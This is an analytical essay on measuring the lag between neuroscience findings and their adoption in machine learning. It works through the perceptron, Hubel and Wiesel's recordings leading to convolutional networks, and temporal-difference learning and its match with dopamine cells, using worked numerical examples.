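# Is the Lag Between Neuroscience Discoveries and Their Use in Machine Learning Shrinking?

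## What the lag is and how it can be measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by adjusting to data rather than by following rules written by a person. Some of its methods come from discoveries about the brain. The transfer lag is the number of years from the publication of such a discovery to a stated stage of its use in machine learning. This took decades for the best-known early examples but only a few years or even months for some recent ones, so the lag seems to be shrinking.

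The evidence is thin. Few cases are well documented, and they are not a random sample. They are on record because somebody used the finding, so the sample leaves out findings that engineers never adopted, a problem known as survivorship bias. Data on recent findings are also right-truncated, meaning that long lags cannot show up yet. A discovery from 2015, for example, cannot yet have a lag of forty years. One would therefore expect to see roughly the same handful of quick transfers whether or not the lag had fallen.

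People in the two fields also disagree about how much each field now contributes to the other. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay named after the research that joins neuroscience and artificial intelligence, describes a loop in which each field keeps improving the other. Ankit Patel, who works in both neuroscience and engineering, argued at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) that building powerful AI models no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. These views don't conflict about the lag, because engineers might now use very few ideas from neuroscience but still adopt them quickly.

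### Networks, training and benchmarks

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The largest networks have many billions of these connection strengths, which are called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating the same steps over a very large number of examples. For each example, the program predicts an answer, measures the error, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

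Some of this came from neuroscience. The Transmitter credits the neuroscientist Donald Hebb, who in 1949 stressed that learning and memory physically happen at the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Adjustable connections have been central to neural networks ever since.

A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed test data and an agreed score, used to rank rival methods. Benchmarks affect the lag a good deal. *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020), a paper on why the two fields have trouble communicating, observes that AI researchers are keen to try brain-inspired designs but lose interest if the designs do not fairly soon improve results on an accepted benchmark. Neuroscientists do not face this pressure. Their funders want to know what goes wrong in disease, so they reward detailed descriptions of the brain's parts, which engineers usually cannot put into a program.

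### What brain-like AGI means

The lag is also relevant to how soon anyone might build brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can figure things out and get things done about as broadly as adult humans can. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that learns and makes decisions by principles similar to the human brain's.

For the term to apply, a system's algorithm has to match the brain's only at a fairly high level of description. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written at length about such systems, writes that the system need not contain every part of the brain, since some people born without a cerebellum hold down jobs and live independently. It also need not simulate spiking neurons, be conscious, or come from a process like evolution. It differs from whole brain emulation, which copies a brain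 in detail in software.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years for brain-like AGI, with uncertainty in both directions. He allows that engineers might reverse-engineer the principles from the brain or reinvent them without studying it. Only reverse engineering involves a transfer from neuroscience, so even a perfectly measured lag would cover only some of the ways brain-like AGI could arrive.

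### Choosing the two dates

A lag is a subtraction, and both of the dates that go into it are open to choice.

The lag can be measured from the first recording, when a laboratory publishes the raw observation; from the accepted interpretation, when most of the field agrees on what the observed cells are doing; or from a computational model, when someone has written the idea down as equations or code. Chance and colleagues give a reason to start late, which is that engineers cannot readily use the discovery of a new type of interneuron (roughly, a cell that links other neurons nearby) until someone explains what the cell does for the circuit. But starting with the model leaves out the years neuroscientists spent getting from the recording to the model, which may be the slowest part of the process.

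The end is just as movable, and three stages are worth keeping apart:

- First use is the first machine-learning paper that builds the finding into an algorithm and cites it.
- Benchmark success is the first time a method based on the finding matches or beats the leading methods on a task the field cares about.
- Standard use is the stage at which the method is a default in widely used machine-learning systems.

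An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that in 1990 a laboratory records cells in the rat brain that fire at an unfamiliar sound and fall silent once the sound has repeated a few times. By 2000 most neuroscientists accept that the cells signal novelty. In 2008 a theorist publishes a computational model of the circuit. A machine-learning paper cites this work and builds a novelty signal into an algorithm in 2011. A descendant of that algorithm beats the leading methods on a recognised task in 2016, and by 2020 the novelty signal is a default in common software. The lag, in years, is then any of the following:

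| Clock starts with | First use (2011) | Benchmark success (2016) | Standard use (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recording (1990) | 21 | 26 | 30 |
| Accepted interpretation (2000) | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| Computational model (2008) | 3 | 8 | 12 |

All of these figures are correct, but comparing figures from different cells of the table is an easy mistake to make. Writers tend to measure an old case, whose outcome they know, from the first recording to standard use. A new case may have reached only first use, and the obvious starting point may be the recent model that the engineers cite. The measured lag then drops from 30 years to 3, even though ideas are moving from neuroscience to machine learning no faster than before.

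The same is true of real data. *Timelines of translational science from technology initiation* examined 138 drugs and biological products that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2010 and 2014. It measured time from when research on a drug's biological target began to grow exponentially, which was 1974 for the median product. The median time from then was 25 years until that research counted as established, 28 years until the first clinical trials and 36 years until approval.

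The best end point depends on the question being asked. First use comes closest to dating when knowledge crosses from one field to the other, and a published paper fixes it to the year. But a paper nobody followed up counts for as much as one that changed the field. Benchmark success filters out papers that led nowhere, but it also depends on factors unrelated to neuroscience. The convolutional network, a design for recognising images with roots in research on the visual cortex, became popular only after a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Chance and colleagues, who recount this history, grant that graphics processors and large datasets may explain the rise as well as anything, since they made such networks practical to train. A lag that ends there partly measures how long computers took to become fast enough. Standard use matters most to a forecaster but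 is the hardest to date, because a method becomes a default gradually.

First use is therefore the better guide to whether ideas are reaching machine learning faster, while the later stages better show when they produce useful results. A lag means little without its start and end dates.

### Which cases count

A case counts as a documented transfer if the machine-learning authors cite the neuroscience finding and the finding shaped the design of their method. Anyone can check the citation, but deciding whether the finding shaped the design takes more judgement, because authors also cite the brain in introductions to make an idea sound natural, and removing such a citation would not change the algorithm.

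Two kinds of resemblance fail the test. One is convergence, in which engineers and neuroscientists arrive at the same mechanism independently, so there is no lag to measure. The other is a comparison with the brain made after the system is built. James DiCarlo described an example at the National Academies workshop. Decades of anatomical work had mapped the connections between visual areas in monkeys without explaining how those areas process what the animal sees. Around 2013 his group used AI engineering tools to tune models until they could recognise objects, and this work eventually led to models that matched the brain's object-recognition pathway. The match was a real result for neuroscience, but it does not show that engineers used any finding about the pathway to design the models.

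Popular histories are looser than this. Chance and colleagues include the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, among the advances "based upon descriptions or theories of brain function", but their sentence does not identify a finding. The Transmitter links dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, to the brain's use of random processes. That link may be right, but a general property of brains has no publication year from which to calculate a lag.

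The rule excludes cases in which an engineer picked up an idea from a colleague or a lecture and never cited it. If citation habits have changed over the decades, it will exclude more cases in one period than in another. There are so few cases that losing even two or three could change the result, but accepting any resemblance that an enthusiast has noticed seems worse.

### How medical researchers measure the same delay

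Medical researchers have measured this kind of lag for longer, under the name "translation lag". *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, a 2008 article in *Science* by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, estimates it at about 24 years.

They took treatments and preventive measures that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed to be effective between 1990 and 2004, and traced each back to the earliest publication or patent on how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on the article, this produced 32 interventions. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of the literature on such lags, give the median lag as 24 years and the interquartile range as 14 to 44 years.

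The choice of start date affected the result here too. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes a secondary analysis that measures the lag from the first description of any agent in the same wider class, which raises the median to 27 years. More surprisingly, interventions that later studies contradicted, or found weaker than first claimed, had a median lag of 44 years, against 17 for those that held up. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before observational studies credited it with implausibly large benefits. Some of the long lags therefore reflect doubtful claims about old substances and are poor evidence of how slowly good ideas move.

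The selection rule is also open to criticism. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* objects that a threshold of 1,000 citations favours treatments for common or high-profile diseases. The threshold excluded bone marrow transplantation and every important antibody treatment for cancer.

Some later papers attach the wrong sample to the 24-year figure. *Tracking biomedical articles along the translational continuum* (Li, Tang and Lu, 2022) attributes it to an analysis of 101 promising interventions. That sample comes from an earlier study by the same research group, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). The error matters because the earlier study ran in the opposite direction. It started with 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic-science journals, that claimed clear promise for therapy or prevention, and followed them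 forward. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had reached a randomised trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of those extensively. Technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to get one.

Tracing successful uses in machine learning back to the neuroscience findings behind them shows how long those successes took, but not how many promising findings were never used. Following findings forward also gives the failure rate, provided that researchers choose the findings before they know the outcomes. The usual lists of brain findings that helped AI, including The Transmitter's, work backwards and don't use even a citation threshold to decide which cases to include.

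Even in medicine, research has not established a general figure for the lag. Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that quantified a lag, but few were comparable. Three estimates agree on the most often repeated average, 17 years, but they cover different parts of the process, and one of them adds together averages from separate studies. There is also no reason to apply 17 or 24 years to machine learning. Ethical approval, several phases of trials and licensing all add time to the development of a medicine, whereas an algorithm can be published without them.

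A brief search found no comparable measurement for findings that pass from neuroscience into machine learning, which is weak evidence that none exists. The citation studies it did find cover the opposite direction, from AI into neuroscience. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) builds a citation network around neuroscience papers to trace AI's place among them. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) reports that since the 1990s AI-related papers have mostly spread less widely within neuroscience than other papers.

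Methods for measuring the lag may already exist. Lu (2024) measured the time to first citation by a clinical paper across more than 23 million biomedical articles. Weber's *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* counts citation generations, the steps in the chain of citations linking a basic paper to one on humans, which gives a lower bound on the delay. Li and colleagues use a paper's wording to place it between basic and clinical science, and suggest that researchers could adapt this measure to computer science. Citation counts alone would include findings that had no influence on a machine-learning design, so someone would also have to read the machine-learning papers to see how they used each finding.

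## Before 2000: the perceptron and the convolutional network

Histories of neuroscience's influence on machine learning nearly always include the perceptron and the convolutional network. In the sceptical essay *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) counts both among the few canonical examples. The convolutional network is also the main reason people think the early transfers were slow, since about fifty years passed between the neural recordings that inspired it and its general adoption. The early transfers look less uniformly slow when each stage is dated separately.

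### The perceptron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the nerve cell as a kind of switch that fires only when enough of its inputs are active. They showed that networks of such switches can carry out logical operations. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron combined switch-like units and adjustable connections in a network that learned to recognise patterns. The lag to first use is 15 years from the neuron model and 9 years from Hebb's proposal.

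These lags are short partly because both start from a theory, so nobody had to wait for neuroscientists to work out what a puzzling recording meant. McCulloch and Pitts published in a journal of mathematical biophysics, and Rosenblatt published in *Psychological Review*, under a title that described the perceptron as a model of how the brain stores information. The same small community read both literatures, which also helped keep the lags short but makes the case weak evidence about how fast ideas cross between separate fields.

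The later stages took far longer. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, recalled in 1975 that researchers had gradually found the perceptron less capable than they had hoped. Networks of adjustable units became the leading method in machine learning only around 2012, 69 years after McCulloch and Pitts's paper and 63 years after Hebb's book.

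### What Hubel and Wiesel recorded

The convolutional network goes back to recordings from cats. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used fine electrodes to record from single cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, while they shone patterns of light at the animal. They wanted to map each cell's receptive field, the region of the visual field in which light changes how often the cell fires. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, described fields made of adjacent regions, where light in one region made the cell fire more and light in the next made it fire less.

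Three years later, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reported a larger sample of 303 cells and a second type of cell. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the cells as simple. Many simple cells responded best to a narrow slit of light at a particular angle and place. Turning the slit by more than five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Lighting the whole field had little or no effect because the excitatory and inhibitory regions almost cancelled out.

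The other 70 cells were complex. A complex cell also responded best to lines at a particular angle, but the line's position mattered much less. One responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere within a field three degrees across.

Hubel and Wiesel suggested a wiring scheme that would explain the difference. In this scheme, a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle but have fields at slightly different positions. A line at that angle would then excite at least one of the simple cells wherever it fell in the area, and this would excite the complex cell. They called such schemes tentative and warned against taking them literally. They also speculated that complex cells could be a step towards recognising a shape wherever its image lands on the retina. An animal has to do this, and it would be wasteful to keep thousands of cells for each shape, one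 for every position.

1962 is therefore a good date to start counting from. That paper was the first to describe complex cells, and it included the recordings, an interpretation of them and a rough idea of the computation, so it makes little difference here which of the three we count from.

### The neocognitron

Engineers picked up this research quickly. In *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, published seven years after the 1962 paper, Fukushima (1969) described a layered network based on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Its units detected dots, short lines at particular angles and the ends of lines, and he intended it as a first step towards a machine that could read handwriting. But Fukushima set the connections by hand, so the network learned nothing from data, and under a strict definition it isn't machine learning.

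The usual date for first use is 1980. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) presented a network that learned and that alternated two kinds of layer. The first kind contains S-cells, which correspond to simple cells and each detect one feature at one place. The second contains C-cells, which correspond to complex cells. Each C-cell receives signals from a patch of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, and it responds strongly if at least one of them does. The neocognitron had three such pairs of layers in sequence. Cells near the input detected fragments of a character, cells further on detected combinations of fragments, and cells in the last layer responded to whole characters wherever they appeared.

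Fukushima credited this hierarchy to Hubel and Wiesel, citing their 1962 and 1965 papers. He knew that it no longer held in its original form, because other experimenters had found connections that reach complex cells without passing through simple ones. But he kept it as a description of the main stream of information.

He also assumed that the S-cells were sorted into groups called cell-planes, and that every cell in a plane had the same pattern of input connections, shifted to a different position. During training, the network strengthened the connections of the S-cell that responded most strongly to a pattern, and made the same change to all the other cells in its plane. Fukushima wrote that nobody knew whether this assumption held for real nervous systems.

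In a small test, Fukushima showed a simulated network the digits 0 to 4 on a 16-by-16 grid, 20 times each, without telling it which digit was which. Afterwards each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, even when he moved it or distorted it somewhat. The network could also distinguish all ten digits, but only if he tuned the settings carefully, and his computer had too little memory for a larger network. He did not compare the neocognitron with rival methods on a shared set of images, so the paper marks only first use, 18 years after 1962.

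### One filter at every position

The rule that all cells in a plane share one pattern of connections became central to later networks. A row of eight pixels is enough to show how it works.

Take a filter with three weights: −1, 2 and −1. It resembles a simple cell with an excitatory centre and inhibitory flanks. Place it over the first three pixels, multiply each pixel by the weight above it, and add up the results. Then move the filter one pixel to the right and do the same again. If the pixels are x₁ to x₈, the output at position i is

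yᵢ = −xᵢ + 2xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₂

and there are six outputs. This sliding operation is a convolution, which gives the network its name. Now let a single bright pixel stand for a line, and put it in three different places:

| | Line at pixel 3 | Line at pixel 4 | Line at pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Filter outputs | −1 2 −1 0 0 0 | 0 −1 2 −1 0 0 | 0 0 −1 2 −1 0 |
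| Largest output in each group of three | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

The filter gives its strongest output, 2, wherever the line is. If all eight pixels are bright, every output is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, much as Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells barely responded to diffuse light.

The last row of the table shows the step that corresponds to the complex cells, which engineers call pooling. Moving the line from pixel 3 to pixel 4 changes the filter outputs but not the pooled values. Moving it to pixel 5 changes the pooled values too, because the line crosses into the next group. Another round of filtering and pooling over a wider area can cancel the effect of that shift as well, which is why the layers alternate several times.

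The six outputs have three connections each, 18 in all, but the network has only three different weights to learn because every position shares them. Whatever it learns at one position therefore applies to the whole row. If each position had its own weights, the network would have 18 to learn, and it would need training examples with lines at every position before it could detect them everywhere.

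### Training the filters with backpropagation

The neocognitron learned from unlabeled images, so its filters came to detect whatever patterns recurred, whether or not they helped distinguish one digit from another. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a similar network with backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the final answer and calculates how much each weight contributed to that error. When several positions share a weight, the program adds up the corrections from all of them.

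Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, tested this on handwritten zip codes from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. After about three days of training on a workstation, it misread 3.4% of the test digits. It read all the printed digits in the test set correctly, so its error on the handwritten ones works out to about 4.6%. When allowed to reject doubtful cases, the network reached 1% error on handwriting by rejecting 9% of the digits, although the group chose the rejection thresholds using the test set itself.

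They judged that the results appeared to be at the state of the art. The paper gives no side-by-side comparison with other methods, so the date for benchmark success rests on their judgement. Commercial use supports that judgement. According to *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010), banks began using a descendant of this system to read cheques in 1993, and by the late 1990s it was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. If 1989 counts as the date of benchmark success, the lag from 1962 is 27 years.

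Neuroscience's influence on the 1989 network is harder to judge. Le Cun and colleagues justified the shared filters by arguing that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, and that the strokes of a distorted digit may be slightly out of place. They credited the technique to a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and described their alternating layers as "reminiscent of" the neocognitron. Their reference list does not include Hubel and Wiesel. The companion paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), likewise presented the design as constraints taken from the task.

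LeCun's later accounts differ in emphasis. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio trace the idea of connecting each unit to a small patch of the input to the perceptron, and date it to almost the same time as the cat recordings. By 2010 LeCun and colleagues were calling the whole family of networks "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures" and matching filters to simple cells and pooling to complex cells. The 1989 paper counts as a documented transfer only because it cites Fukushima's work, which cited Hubel and Wiesel.

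### What changed in 2012

For the next two decades, convolutional networks did well on documents and some other tasks, such as finding faces, but did not become the usual way to recognise objects in photographs. In 2010, shortly before that changed, LeCun and colleagues reported results on Caltech-101, a benchmark of photographs sorted by the object they show. Their best network correctly classified 65.5% of images after training on 30 per category, which made it about as accurate as a popular system built on hand-designed features. They said the main obstacle was that these networks needed large numbers of labelled images.

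In 2012, AlexNet had enough labelled images and computing power to win the ImageNet contest, showing that a large convolutional network could beat hand-designed features on varied photographs as well as on digits. Convolutional networks then came to dominate computer vision. AlexNet still broadly followed the 1989 design of shared filters, pooling and backpropagation, and its win did not depend on any new finding about the brain.

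Strictly speaking, a contest win shows success on a benchmark, not standard use, so 2012 is the earliest reasonable date for standard use, and the true date is probably a little later. Using 2012 gives a lag of 50 years.

| Stage | Year | Years since 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima's network with hand-set connections | 1969 | 7 |
| First use: the neocognitron | 1980 | 18 |
| Benchmark success on handwritten digits | 1989 | 27 |
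| First commercial cheque readers | 1993 | 31 |
| Start of standard use: ImageNet | 2012 | 50 |

The longest gap between the three main stages is the last, the 23 years from 1989 to 2012. By 1989, engineers already had the idea from neuroscience and a working way to train networks based on it, but they lacked enough data and computing power.

### Did the crucial idea come from the brain?

Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, but he objects that their decisive assumption, identical filters across the whole visual field, contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel found. In their 1959 paper, some cells had long narrow centres, others had large centres, and many had flanks of unequal size and shape. The receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, a wide spread given that the sharpest part of our vision covers about 1 degree. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel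 reported that fields get larger with distance from the centre of gaze, in a paper Fukushima did not cite. The false assumption proved extremely useful because it lets the network share weights. Gershman makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where he thinks most of the relevant biology came after the algorithms.

The change in receptive field size across the visual field is stronger evidence against the convolutional design than the variety among cells. A convolutional layer has many planes, each with its own filter, so two neighbouring cells with differently shaped fields could belong to different planes. But the design requires each type of cell to recur, at the same size, everywhere in the visual field. Hubel and Wiesel did report a kind of recurrence, with each small region represented repeatedly, for one orientation after another, but the size of the fields is not constant.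 Fukushima had less excuse than Gershman suggests, because he cited the 1962 paper, which already mentions that receptive fields are smaller in the part of the cortex that serves the centre of gaze.

Gershman agrees that inspiration is always loose, since no engineer could copy every detail of the cortex and trying would probably be a mistake. But he worries that this makes the word meaningless, because people could then call almost any design brain-inspired. He also argues that nobody can decide which details to keep without already having a computational framework to bring to the data.

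The worry seems right in general but too strong for this case. Fukushima took the alternation of S-cells and C-cells specifically from Hubel and Wiesel, whom he cited, and used it for a purpose they had suggested, recognising a shape wherever it falls. So the neuroscientists supplied a little of the computational framework as well as the recordings. The shared filters also come partly from their work. The wiring they proposed for a complex cell needs several simple cells that prefer the same angle at staggered positions, which amounts to a few local copies of one filter. Fukushima extended the copying to the entire visual field, which conflicts with the recordings. He did so because he wanted a network that ignored position, and his earlier one, the cognitron, had treated a shifted pattern as a new pattern.

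One experiment by LeCun and colleagues bears on how much of the later success came from the ideas borrowed from neuroscience. They left the filters at random values, trained only the classifier on the network's output, and still got 62.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, against 65.5% for the best trained version. Much of the accuracy evidently came from the architecture. But the random filters were still shared across positions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pooling, which has a good claim to come from neuroscience, from the effect of sharing filters across the whole image, which mostly does not.

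The case therefore counts as a documented transfer of the alternating layers, and 18 years is a fair measure of the lag to first use. The 27- and 50-year lags are for a hybrid, in which an idea from the cortex succeeded together with an engineering assumption and a training method that did not come from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings.

### How slow the early record was

The two early cases give lags to first use of 9, 15 and 18 years, though the 18 falls to 7 if Fukushima's hand-set network of 1969 counts. Three figures from two cases, two of them measured to the same paper by Rosenblatt, can't establish what was typical before 2000, but they do rule out the claim that every early transfer took decades to begin. The lags of half a century or more are all measured to standard use, which both methods reached only when large networks became practical to train. A recent lag to first use should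 therefore be compared with the early lags of 9 to 18 years.

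## Dopamine and reward learning: a transfer in the other direction

Gershman's canonical examples of brain-inspired AI also include reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Its central algorithm closely matches the firing of dopamine cells. Richard Sutton set out the algorithm in 1988, and the recordings it matches were published between 1990 and 1993, so engineers can't have copied it from them. The only lag in this case is therefore from machine learning to neuroscience.

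### The temporal-difference error

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained temporal-difference learning with the example of a weather forecaster. On Monday the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare each forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference method raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

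Temporal-difference learning can also make better use of experience. Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game, moves from there to a position that loses 90% of the time, and happens to win. A method that learns only from final results would rate the unfamiliar position as winning, while a temporal-difference method would rate it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

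In reinforcement learning, the forecast is of future reward. Let V(s) be the total reward the learner expects from situation s onwards, and let s′ be the next situation. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward received between s and s′, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that things are going better than predicted. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

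In a simple example, a monkey sees a light, waits, and gets a drop of juice worth 1. γ is 1, every prediction starts at 0, and each prediction is corrected by half its error. The prediction before the light stays at 0 because the light comes on at unpredictable times. On the first trial, the only error comes with the juice, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the prediction for the wait rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from the light to the wait gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the prediction for the light rises to 0.25. The error at the juice falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

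| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Over repeated trials, the error moves from the juice to the light. If the expected juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

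### From animal learning to an algorithm

Psychologists had studied this kind of learning for decades. In one type of experiment, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows, but the rat learns nothing about the sound, an effect called blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains blocking by assuming that animals learn only when their predictions are wrong. The rat already predicts the food from the light, so it has no prediction error from which to learn about the sound.

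Two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, had already published this rule in 1960 as a way to train networks. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto pointed this out in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987).

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot predict when the reward will come. *Toward a modern theory of adaptive networks* (Sutton and Barto, 1981) extended the rule to events within a trial. Sutton and Barto's 1987 model of conditioning was a minor variant of an algorithm Sutton had developed for the engineering problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. In 1988 Sutton separated the prediction method from the larger systems that used it and proved that its predictions converge in some special cases. He traced the method's earliest use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which corrected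 its rating of each position by comparing it with the rating of the next.

### The match with dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain cells deep in the brain release over wide areas. Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from these cells in monkeys and published the results from 1990 to 1993. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) interpreted the recordings using temporal-difference theory. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), the paper people usually cite, describes how the recordings match the theory.

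To get juice in one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on. Before training, most dopamine cells fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing rate fell well below normal at the time the juice was due. The errors in the table change in the same way.

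The match was imperfect. Each type of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the cells, and the cells also fired at unfamiliar stimuli unrelated to reward. The model also assumed that the brain keeps a separate signal for each moment after the light, though Schultz and colleagues conceded that virtually nothing was known about how it might do this.

Still, neuroscientists had used a theory from machine learning to explain recordings they already had. The two lines of work were not completely independent, because both had drawn on animal learning theory. Schultz used its concepts in his experiments, according to a profile from the Society for Neuroscience (2022).

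### What the animal experiments contributed

Even if the brain recordings came too late to inspire the temporal-difference algorithm, experiments on animal behaviour might have inspired it. Schultz and colleagues wrote that the experiments did, but Gershman accepts this "only in a fairly weak sense". He points out that Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper and their 1990 chapter drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the algorithm. He argues that if the data had been such a powerful inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm by 1981. They lacked a clear mathematical statement of the problem, which they spent the intervening years working out. They also knew of some neuroscience, such as Eric Kandel's studies of habituation.

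Gershman probably overstates the contrast between the two papers. In 1988 Sutton listed the 1981 model among the temporal-difference methods proposed to explain conditioning. But he also wrote that nobody had understood how or why such methods worked, which supports Gershman's view of what was missing.

The inference from the delay is weaker, because a finding can inspire work many years later, as with the neocognitron. If a delay after the data were available counted against inspiration, nearly every transfer with a long lag would be ruled out. The delay does show that the data were not enough on their own. They may still have been necessary, or at least useful, because they drew Sutton and Barto's attention to how an animal learns to predict a reward before it arrives.

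One argument for giving animal research more credit is that the two kinds of work were closely connected. Barto and colleagues (1990) hoped that relating conditioning to artificial learning systems would help explain animal behaviour and produce new methods for practical tasks. Both seem to have happened. Samuel's program suggests that engineers could have reached the method without studying animals, but the people who worked out the theory did study them.

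This dispute matters little for measuring the lag. Conditioning experiments measure behaviour, so their results are not findings about the brain. If they were counted anyway, the lag from Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 rule would be 9 years to the 1981 model or 16 years to the 1988 algorithm. Both figures fall within the range of 9 to 18 years for the perceptron and the neocognitron, so including them would hardly change the results for the period before 2000.

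### Distributional learning and the mouse recordings

Twenty years after the dopamine paper, the same thing happened again. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts only the average reward. If a cue brings a reward of 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the prediction settles around 5, even though the reward is never 5. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of possible rewards. It achieved state-of-the-art results on a set of Atari video games. A few months later, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reported a version that did better.

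One way to learn a distribution is to use many predictors that give different weights to good and bad surprises. Suppose a predictor corrects itself by α⁺ times each positive error and α⁻ times each negative one. With the cue above, it settles where the two corrections balance:

½α⁺(10 − V) = ½α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

A predictor that weights positive and negative errors equally settles at the average, 5. One that weights positive errors three times as heavily settles at 7.5, and one that weights negative errors three times as heavily settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 would produce a negative error in the 7.5 predictor and a positive error in the other two. So if dopamine cells work this way, the same reward should make some fire more and others fire less. Under the older theory, they should all respond in the same direction.

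Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested this on mouse recordings that a Harvard laboratory first reported in 2015. In one task, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. When a 5-microlitre drop arrived, 13 of the 40 dopamine cells fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. The drop size at which a cell switched from firing below baseline to firing above it was fairly stable, with estimates from the two halves of the trials correlating at 0.58. Cells that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also tended to switch at larger drops, as the model requires.

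In the other task, five mice smelled odors that signaled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 dopamine cells, 10 responded to the 50% odor significantly more like the 90% odor (optimistic), and 9 significantly more like the 10% odor (pessimistic). Chance alone would have produced about three such cells in total. The team could also roughly reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the cells' responses.

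The evidence is good for a study of this size, but it comes from eleven mice in one laboratory. The experimenters recorded most of the cells in different sessions, so day-to-day changes in a mouse's expectations could have made the cells look more varied than they were. To check this, Dabney and colleagues compared the cells' optimism with how eagerly the mice licked for water and found no relationship. They also found both optimistic and pessimistic cells within single animals.

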